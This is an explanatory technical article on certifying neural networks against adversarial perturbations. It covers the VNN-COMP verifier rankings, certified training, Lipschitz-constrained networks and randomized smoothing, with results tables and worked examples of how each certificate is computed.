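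A benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in one benchmark could total at most six hours. Teams could choose among three machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two each had fewer processors and a GPU.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout scored 0. Finishing before the time limit earned no extra points. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers then scaled each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 and any tool with a negative total received 0, which limits the deterrent against wrong answers. SobolBox, which samples inputs and doesn't prove anything, received 403 penalties on one benchmark under one of the two scoring rules, but could lose no more than that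 benchmark's 100 points.

Nobody knows the right answer for most instances, so the organisers counted a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. In SoundnessBench, though, some answers are known because its designers planted hidden counterexamples.

Two rankings exist because of rounding errors. Some counterexamples violated a property on the machine that found them but not when the organisers ran them again on different hardware. The main ranking rejects these, while the alternative allows a tolerance of one millionth. The last column below divides the alternative score by the number of benchmarks that the tool entered:

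| Tool | Regular benchmarks entered | Main score | Score with tolerance | Average with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 85 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 81 |
| CORA | 14 | 987.2 | 954.6 | 68 |
| NNV | 15 | 796.4 | 697.3 | 46 |
| nnenum | 11 | 740.3 | 740.8 | 67 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 593.3 | 529.0 | 59 |

With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN has the maximum score, so no other tool did better on any regular benchmark. Nearly all the points it lost in the main ranking were on CIFAR-100, where NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances and took first place. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs count as errors and NNV's score drops to 0. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

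The competition probably shows α,β-CROWN at its best. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, including four in the regular track, and every team could tune its tool's parameters before the organisers revealed the final test sets. A user with an unfamiliar network wouldn't have those advantages. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, so its second place may better indicate what such a user can expect.

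The seventh competition was due to take place in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, according to the VNN-COMP website. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced procedures similar to those of previous years and set 30 June as the date for teams to finalise their tools.

### What the tools solved

Kaulen and colleagues sort the benchmarks into fully connected networks, convolutional and residual networks, and complex networks. The complex group includes vision transformers, networks with sigmoid or trigonometric functions, and combinations of several networks. Adding up the correct answers from both tracks, with the tolerance, gives these totals:

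| Network type | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,662 | 1,635 | 1,622 | 1,481 | 1,247 |
| Convolutional and residual | 1,117 | 958 | 654 | 619 | 289 |
| Complex | 669 | 588 | 268 | 288 | 99 |

The fully connected total slightly overstates α,β-CROWN's performance because 1,080 of the instances come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs each. α,β-CROWN solved 555 of the other 582 instances.

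The gaps between the tools are much larger in the other two rows, partly because an instance counts as unsolved if the tool did not enter that benchmark. nnenum handles only ReLU networks and entered 13 of the 25 benchmarks. But even on those 13, α,β-CROWN solved 2,326 instances and nnenum 1,635. The two tied on three benchmarks, and nnenum never solved more. nnenum's specialisation made it quicker on the collision-avoidance networks, where it typically took one to three seconds and α,β-CROWN took about eight. Most of that difference is start-up time, which was 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 6.0 for α,β-CROWN.

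Reluplex sometimes took days on these networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Better hardware since 2017 can't by itself explain such a large difference.

The image benchmarks give the clearest evidence that optimised slopes and splitting help. α,β-CROWN's team removed the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet instances that plain CROWN could already prove. Of the 200 remaining CIFAR-100 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 100, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 unsolved. Of the 200 remaining Tiny ImageNet instances, it proved 137, found counterexamples for 38 and left 25 unsolved.

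In the extended track, α,β-CROWN had or shared the best score on eight of the nine benchmarks. The exception was a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, where NNV reported proofs for 71 of 72 instances and α,β-CROWN for 61. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results on two benchmarks, one with binary networks for traffic signs and one on the stability of a controller for a flying drone. It found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 traffic-sign instances and certified none.

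Several of these benchmarks test properties other than robustness to small changes in a photograph. In one, the verifier must determine whether a network that plans power flows in an electricity grid keeps its violations of physical limits within a tolerance. The network contains sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions, and α,β-CROWN solved 63 of 69 instances. The approach thus extends to other properties as well as other architectures, as long as one can write the property as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.

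### Why 138 million parameters can be easy

VGGNet16 is a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs with 138 million parameters, more than any other network in the competition. Its benchmark has 18 instances, in which the attacker can change anywhere from one randomly chosen pixel value to all 150,528. α,β-CROWN solved all 18, proving 17 and finding a counterexample to the other. nnenum solved 15, PyRAT 14 and NNV one.

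Much smaller networks gave α,β-CROWN more trouble:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generator joined to a second network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
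| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

It did worst of all on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, where it solved 125 of 200 instances.

A parameter makes verification harder only if it helps create uncertainty. In VGGNet16, a single fully connected layer holds about 103 million of the 138 million parameters, but it computes weighted sums, which linear bounds represent exactly. The uncertainty comes from the ReLUs between such layers, and only from those the attacker can switch on or off.

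VGGNet16's first layer has 64 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, and about 3.2 million outputs. Changing one pixel value affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of them. The affected area grows in later layers, but many of the ReLUs in it will receive inputs that stay on one side of zero. If the perturbation radius is small enough, this can be true even when every pixel may change.

The comparison isn't controlled, because the benchmarks use different properties, radii and time limits, and the easy CIFAR-100 instances had been removed before the competition started. Eighteen instances is also a very small sample, but it is enough to show that having more than 100 million parameters doesn't by itself make a network impossible to verify.

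The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of uncertain ReLUs. Its designers take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3, for instance, simply passes z on. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are uncertain. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 instances, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. A network's robustness can't change when its function stays the same, so any extra failures on the rewritten versions come entirely from the verifier.

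### What still limits a general verifier

auto_LiRPA's rules cover convolutions, pooling, recurrent networks, transformers and many nonlinear functions, but a new kind of operation still needs a new rule. Other restrictions come from the competition's formats and from the need to keep problems manageable. Databases sometimes use a tree of networks in which the output of one decides which network runs next. The designers of one benchmark replaced this switching with a single larger network because verifiers handled it poorly or not at all. The YOLO benchmark likewise uses a much smaller network than the real detector. A proof about the replacement doesn't carry over to the original system.

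Memory is a tighter constraint for large networks. To find the ranges of a layer's values, the verifier may need a coefficient for every pair of value and network input. VGGNet16 has 150,528 inputs, and its last convolutional layer has 100,352 outputs. Storing a coefficient for each pair would take about 60 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format, while the largest GPU in the competition had 24. The verifier can process the outputs in smaller groups, skip ReLUs already known to be stable, or use looser bounds that require less computation for some layers. These options save memory but sacrifice time or precision. Branch and bound uses more memory because each case has its own ranges, αs and βs.

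Depth makes this worse, because loose ranges in one layer make more ReLUs uncertain in the next. Optimised slopes slow the loosening and splitting can undo it for ReLUs, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of splits. The 71 unsolved CIFAR-100 instances involve networks with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and a time limit of 100 seconds. More time would probably solve some of them, but Kaulen and colleagues give no results showing how many.

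Companies outside research can already use α,β-CROWN through a MATLAB support package from MathWorks. The package accepts models from PyTorch and in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. Its guide, released with R2026a, shows how to check that a collision-avoidance network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Either format gives the verifier the network's full structure and every weight. Someone with only black-box access can still use a decision-based attack but cannot run α,β-CROWN, so the model's owner has to run it. An outsider then has to trust the owner's report or find another way to check it.

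## Networks designed and trained to be certified

α,β-CROWN can analyse almost any network, but it often fails to prove anything useful about one that nobody built with proofs in mind. A developer who wants certificates can instead fit the network to the proof. Certified training adjusts the weights so that a verifier's bounds come out tight. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can enlarge a change, so a certified radius follows directly from the scores.

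A comparison in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* shows how much the weights matter. All the networks have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture with ReLUs and classify CIFAR-10 pictures. The verifier used branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, and all results are in per cent:

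| Training | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| For certification | 2/255 | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| For certification | 8/255 | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |

The adversarially trained networks may be robust on many images, but the verifier could prove this for almost none of them. The verifier handles the same layers well in the other two networks, so a missing bounding rule can't explain the failure.

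### Training on an upper bound

Ideally, robust training would minimise the worst loss that any change in the ball can cause. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as complete verification, so developers approximate it. Adversarial training uses a lower bound, the loss at the point an attack finds, while certified training uses an upper bound.

The usual upper bound comes from interval arithmetic. Intervals give a lowest possible margin mⱼ over each rival class j, and the training loss is

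log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

Suppose there are two classes and the lowest margin in the ball is 0.5. PGD finds a point where the margin is 1, and interval bounds prove only that the margin is at least −1. The true worst-case loss is then 0.47, but adversarial training uses 0.31 and interval training uses 1.31.

Training can lower the interval loss by making the network more robust or by making the intervals more accurate. In the earlier example of a network that adds the difference and the sum of two pixels, intervals gave twice the true output range. A network that doubles the first pixel directly has the same outputs, but its interval bounds are exact, so its loss is lower. Interval training favours such weights, which restricts the functions the network can easily learn and helps explain the drop in accuracy.

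Intervals in an untrained network can become very wide. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) therefore start training at ε = 0 in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, and gradually raise it to the target. They also choose initial weights that make the intervals grow at a constant rate through the layers.

### Why looser bounds often train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), by Jovanović and colleagues, reports that training with intervals often gives higher certified accuracy than training with the tighter relaxations of DeepZ or CROWN. This is surprising because tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case, so they should make a better training loss. Tighter relaxations do certify more images on a fixed MNIST network with ordinary training.

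Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent works best when the loss changes smoothly with the weights, and tighter relaxations can make the loss jump. For example, CROWN chooses the lower line for a ReLU that minimizes the area of the relaxation. If the input ranges from −1 to 0.99, that line has slope 0, and the ReLU's lower bound is 0. If a small weight update raises the upper end of the range to 1.01, the line has slope 1, and the lower bound drops to −1. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

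According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), tight relaxations also make the loss more sensitive to small changes, which suggests that it has more local minima where training can get stuck. The paper proposes smoothing the loss to address this. Mao and colleagues acknowledge such attempts but say that intervals remain the most effective relaxation for training.

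Another explanation is that a relaxation that is loose on an ordinary network can be fairly tight on a network trained with it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that interval training makes bounds lose less precision as they pass through the layers, while training with other relaxations doesn't.

Training with tighter bounds tends to produce lower certified accuracy than training with intervals, but this paradox does not always hold. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the final output. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, it certified 57.11 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, compared with 55.99 per cent for pure intervals. At 8/255, pure intervals did better, with 35.28 per cent compared with 32.59.

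### Mixing attacks with intervals

Interval training overestimates the worst-case loss and attacks underestimate it, so newer methods combine them. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval loss, the example above gives 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1.31 = 0.41, which is closer to the true 0.47 than either loss alone. SABR instead computes interval bounds over a small box around the adversarial image that PGD finds.

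These losses are no longer upper bounds, but this can't produce a false certificate, because the proof comes from a verifier that runs after training and doesn't depend on how the weights were chosen. However, fast interval bounds may no longer suffice for the proof, so these methods rely on branch and bound.

The CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues, in per cent, show what the mixture gains:

| Training | Clean, for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
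|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |

Ordinary training gives the same architecture a clean accuracy of 91.27 per cent. Even with MTL-IBP, certified training lowers this by about 12 points at 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255.

Mao and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons had exaggerated progress because the older methods were poorly tuned. With better tuning, a corrected implementation and a consistent verifier, interval training's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from the published 52.85 per cent to 55.99 per cent. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13, although its clean accuracy was still nearly six points higher.

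In the opening comparison, each network trained for certification is a "student" that learns from an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. The student is trained to match the teacher's internal features, while interval bounds keep it verifiable. Over six runs at a radius of 2/255, this method averaged 81.59 per cent clean and 64.43 per cent certified accuracy. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, at the smaller radius of 1/255, it averaged 28.62 per cent clean and 14.12 per cent certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues have the student match the teacher's class probabilities instead, and report up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than with feature matching in the same setup.

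Certified accuracy at 8/255 has improved slowly. The benchmark lists a published figure of 34.97 per cent for interval training in 2021, and the feature-imitation method averaged 35.05 per cent in 2026. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, where Lipschitz-based methods are known to do better.

### Reading the radius off the margin

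A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly its scores can change. If F(x) is the list of scores for an input x, then for any two inputs

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

With ℓ2 distances on both sides, the certified radius is

margin / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because the margin depends on two scores. If L is 1 and the attacker changes the input by 1, the list of scores can move by at most 1. The most harmful move lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by about 0.71 each, which reduces the margin by about 1.41. A margin of 1 therefore stays positive under any input change smaller than 1/√2, or about 0.71.

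Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the certified radius, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant L both grow tenfold. *Lipschitz Thinking* illustrates this with ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network. On one CIFAR-10 image its margin was 10.2, yet the label changed at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

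The global Lipschitz bound in CNN-Cert's experiments quickly became loose with depth. Dividing each layer's weights by the most they can stretch an input makes every factor in that bound 1, but the product can still be loose. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two values and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 1, but together they shrink both values tenfold, so the true constant is 0.1 and a certified radius based on the bound of 1 is ten times too small.

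### Orthogonal layers

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every change. In two dimensions, they are rotations and reflections. One way to train such a layer is to learn the angle of a rotation by gradient descent and compute the weights from it. The layer then stays orthogonal at any angle. Similar formulas work for larger matrices.

Convolutions are harder, because a filter whose weights form a vector of length 1 can still enlarge a change to the image. For example, a filter might multiply two neighbouring pixels by 0.6 and 0.8 and add the results. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 then raises every output by 0.14, so the change grows by 40 per cent.

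*Lipschitz Thinking* describes several ways to make a convolution orthogonal. Cayley and BRO layers use a Fourier transform to split the image into frequencies. The convolution then acts on each frequency through a separate small matrix, and it is orthogonal if all these matrices are. This requires a transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution from small orthogonal pieces and produces an ordinary filter that the user can store. SOC computes the convolution as a truncated series for each input, which makes the network slower to run.

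Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid filters. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero value, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. A LipNeXt layer therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in various directions and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and a nonlinear function. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

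Other common components need replacing too:

- **ReLU** never enlarges a change but can erase one, which wastes margin. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort values in small groups. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some of them.
- **A residual connection** can double a change, and ten in a row could enlarge it 1,024 times, so designers use special residual layers with a constant of 1.
- **Layer normalization** can enlarge a change without limit when the values it normalizes are nearly equal.
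- **Standard attention** has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

The constraint thus affects nearly every part of the design. A network can satisfy it and still have tiny margins, so training must also increase the margins.

### GloRo networks

GloRo networks, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed in 2021, build the margin requirement into the classification task. They add an extra class for "not certified" and give it the score

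runner-up score + √2 Lε.

Suppose the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.2, and L is 1. For ε = 0.5, the extra class scores 2.91, so the original class still scores highest and the prediction is certified. For ε = 0.6, the extra class scores highest, at 3.05, so the network abstains. The radius formula gives a consistent result, since 0.8/√2 is about 0.57, which lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

Training then uses the usual classification loss on all classes, including the extra one. For a certified correct answer, the correct class's score must exceed the runner-up's by a large enough margin. GloRo networks don't need orthogonal weights. The program estimates L from the layers, and because L appears in the loss, training tends to keep it small. Each layer must still have a finite Lipschitz constant that the program can bound.

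### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent ℓ2 results come from LipNeXt and from BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. Hu and colleagues report these figures, in per cent:

| Network | Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
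| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| The same | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| BRONet, 86 million, with generated images | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for a larger radius | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy among these networks, LipNeXt's, is only about two points below the 94.78 per cent of the ordinary network on RobustBench's list. The gap would be larger in a like-for-like comparison, because LipNeXt had extra training images and is unusually large for such small images. On ImageNet the gap is much wider. Ordinary networks passed 75 per cent about a decade ago, while the best Lipschitz network has 57 per cent clean accuracy with two billion parameters.

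The radii are also small. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 36 grey levels, or all of them by about 0.65 levels each. A radius of 108/255 lets every value change by about 1.95 levels, so a certificate at that radius also covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8 per cent of the test images at this ℓ2 radius. The feature-imitation method certifies 64.43 per cent at the slightly larger ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but its clean accuracy is 11 points lower than LipNeXt's.

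Hu and colleagues say that LipNeXt keeps improving as it grows, unlike earlier Lipschitz networks. Their ImageNet results support this, but the gains are modest. Doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 1.3 points at a radius of 1. At 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.5 points higher than BRONet's, with about 23 times as many parameters, although BRONet was also trained on generated images.

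More training data also improves certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent. Since each further gain requires doubling the data again, more data alone is unlikely to close the gap.

### A nearly free certificate, for models built to have one

The main argument for Lipschitz networks is that certifying a prediction takes little computation at run time. The user runs the network once, subtracts the runner-up's score from the top score and divides by a constant. If the orthogonal weights are stored in advance, the certificate adds almost no computation to the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* says that no currently known method gives such a guarantee with less computation. Branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, could take up to 69 days to process 10,000 images one at a time.

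This speed makes it practical to check every input as it arrives. A system could act automatically on predictions with a large certified radius and send the rest to a person. A slow verifier is better suited to testing a model before release.

Cullen and colleagues accept that Lipschitz methods are fast, but object that they support fewer architectures than randomized smoothing and often give smaller certificates. Certified training is less limited by architecture because it works with ordinary convolutional networks, but the developer still has to train the network so that its robustness can be proved.

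Neither approach can certify a finished model of another design. For the ResNet-56 image described above, even the exact Lipschitz constant couldn't give a radius above 0.07, because a change of about that size alters the prediction. Replacing the model's layers with orthogonal ones would create a different network that needs training from scratch. A finished model can be used as a teacher to train a student network, but the certificates apply only to the student.

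The developer also has to choose the norm and a target radius before training. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for their two radii, and clean accuracy was 16 points lower for the model with the larger radius. Someone who has already trained a large model would need another training run to get certificates this way, and would probably have to accept lower accuracy.

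## Randomized smoothing: a certificate that does not look inside the model

Randomized smoothing can also provide certificates for a finished model by changing how it makes predictions. The model classifies many noisy copies of an input, and the most common class becomes the prediction. The class counts give a certified ℓ2 radius. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers randomized smoothing as a module.

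Two groups had already proved guarantees for this procedure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave a formula for the largest radius that can be certified from the votes. Later methods build on this formula.

### From votes to a radius

Call the original model f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value independently, and returns the class that f is then most likely to predict. Suppose f predicts the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g keeps predicting the top class under every change with an ℓ2 size below

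R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2.33 for 0.99. Most researchers replace p_B with 1 − p_A, the highest value it could have, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. Cohen and colleagues consider all base classifiers that assign the top class to a share p_A of the original cloud, and identify the one that would lose the most votes for that class after the move. This classifier assigns the top class to the points whose probability density falls by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, these are the points furthest in the direction opposite to δ, so the worst classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right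 angles to δ.

This boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre of the original cloud. A shorter change cannot move the centre across it, so the top class keeps its majority. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.989, the distance is about 1.15, and after a change of size 1 the top class still gets at least 61 per cent of the votes.

The smoothed version of a real network may be robust well beyond R, because the network is probably not the worst case. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities p_A and p_B alone. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and R equals the distance to the decision boundary.

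### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from this count. The bound may be wrong with probability at most α, the failure probability, which they set to 0.001.
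4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck, and counting those votes again would make its share look too high.

With σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the procedure gives approximately these results:

| Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on p_A | Certified ℓ2 radius |
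|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 50,400 | 0.499 | None (abstains) |

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 1.9, because 100,000 votes can't rule out that f errs on a few noisy copies in 100,000. The bound after n unanimous votes is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly. A million unanimous votes would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

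A failure probability of 0.001 means that among 10,000 certificates, up to ten could be false on average. These failures come from unlucky noise draws. Even an attacker who knows everything about the model can't raise the probability above 0.001, because that limit holds for every input.

Making a prediction takes far fewer samples than certifying one. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict with 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12 per cent of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. A system that uses smoothing therefore needs a way to handle abstentions.

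In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Using a ResNet-50 network, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of 500 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 127/255, or about 0.5. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67 per cent. At a radius of 1, the best certified accuracy was 37 per cent.

### Removing the noise before classifying

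The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that was not trained on heavily noisy images usually gets a tiny radius or none, because its predictions vary widely across noisy copies of the same image. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training.

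Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. The two networks together act as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. Salman and colleagues trained the first denoisers for this purpose in 2020 and reached only 33 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step, so they are already trained denoisers. They learn from mixtures of the form

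√k · image + √(1 − k) · noise,

where k falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. To remove noise of strength σ, Carlini and colleagues choose the step at which (1 − k)/k = σ², multiply the noisy image by √k and run the diffusion model once. Running all the remaining steps makes sharper pictures but worse predictions, because each step adds fresh noise and the model fills in details that were not in the original.

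With a publicly available diffusion model and classifier, and no further training, they certified 71.1 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. The previous best figure for any method was 57 per cent. Their results for each noise level, in per cent, also show the main trade-off in smoothing:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
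| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros result from the sampling limit. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, so even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25. Larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. The usual headline figures use the best σ for each radius, so they describe several classifiers rather than one. At a radius of 3, the best earlier method had a higher certified accuracy than theirs, at 23.4 per cent.

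Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than Lipschitz networks do. At a radius of 1, Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached 54.3 per cent certified and 77.1 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 22.4 and 41.0 per cent for LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network. The smoothed classifier had the advantage of training on a larger dataset. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per certificate, and its certificates have no failure probability.

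### Results since 2025

The denoiser's mistakes limit these results. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. Adding more noise can therefore move the denoised image further from the classifier's training images. They use PGD-like gradient steps to find noise that makes the classifier's loss high, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

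This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62 to 74 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and from 54 to 64 per cent at 1.0. Fine-tuning on ordinary random noise gave 68 and 59 per cent in the same experiments. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new state of the art, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images. The standard error of the 74 per cent figure is about four points, so it isn't clearly better than the 71.1 per cent that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images with a larger classifier. The lead at a radius of 1.0 is more convincing.

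In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) address the trade-off in σ by choosing it separately for each input. This can invalidate the certificate if the attacker's perturbation also changes σ, because the theorem compares two noise clouds of the same size. They prove that the certificate holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, they treat the choice of σ as another classification problem and smooth that classifier too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up.

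The method takes about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier methods with input-dependent noise, by a relative 15.6 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0 per cent at 0.75. Sun and colleagues also report advantages of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

### What each certificate costs

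Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at Cohen and colleagues' 110 seconds per image, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one GPU. Newer GPUs are faster, but diffusion models and modern classifiers are also much larger than ResNet-50.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' combined model processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 GPU, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. A certificate based on 10,000 copies would take about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for each copy. The noisy copies don't depend on each other, so splitting them across many GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

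Park and colleagues replace the sampling with a second network that predicts the top class's share of the vote in a single run. Because this network can be wrong, they compare its predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images. They then choose a margin at least as large as the network's overestimate on nearly all these images, and subtract it from every later prediction. If the network predicts a share of 0.97 and the margin is 0.05, the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.92), or about 0.70.

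Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's, and the method takes less total computation after about 100,000 inputs. But the guarantee assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the images used to set the margin. I think this is a serious weakness in a defence against attackers, who choose their inputs. An attacker could look for images on which the second network overestimates the vote by more than the margin. Ordinary smoothing doesn't have this problem because it draws new samples for each input.

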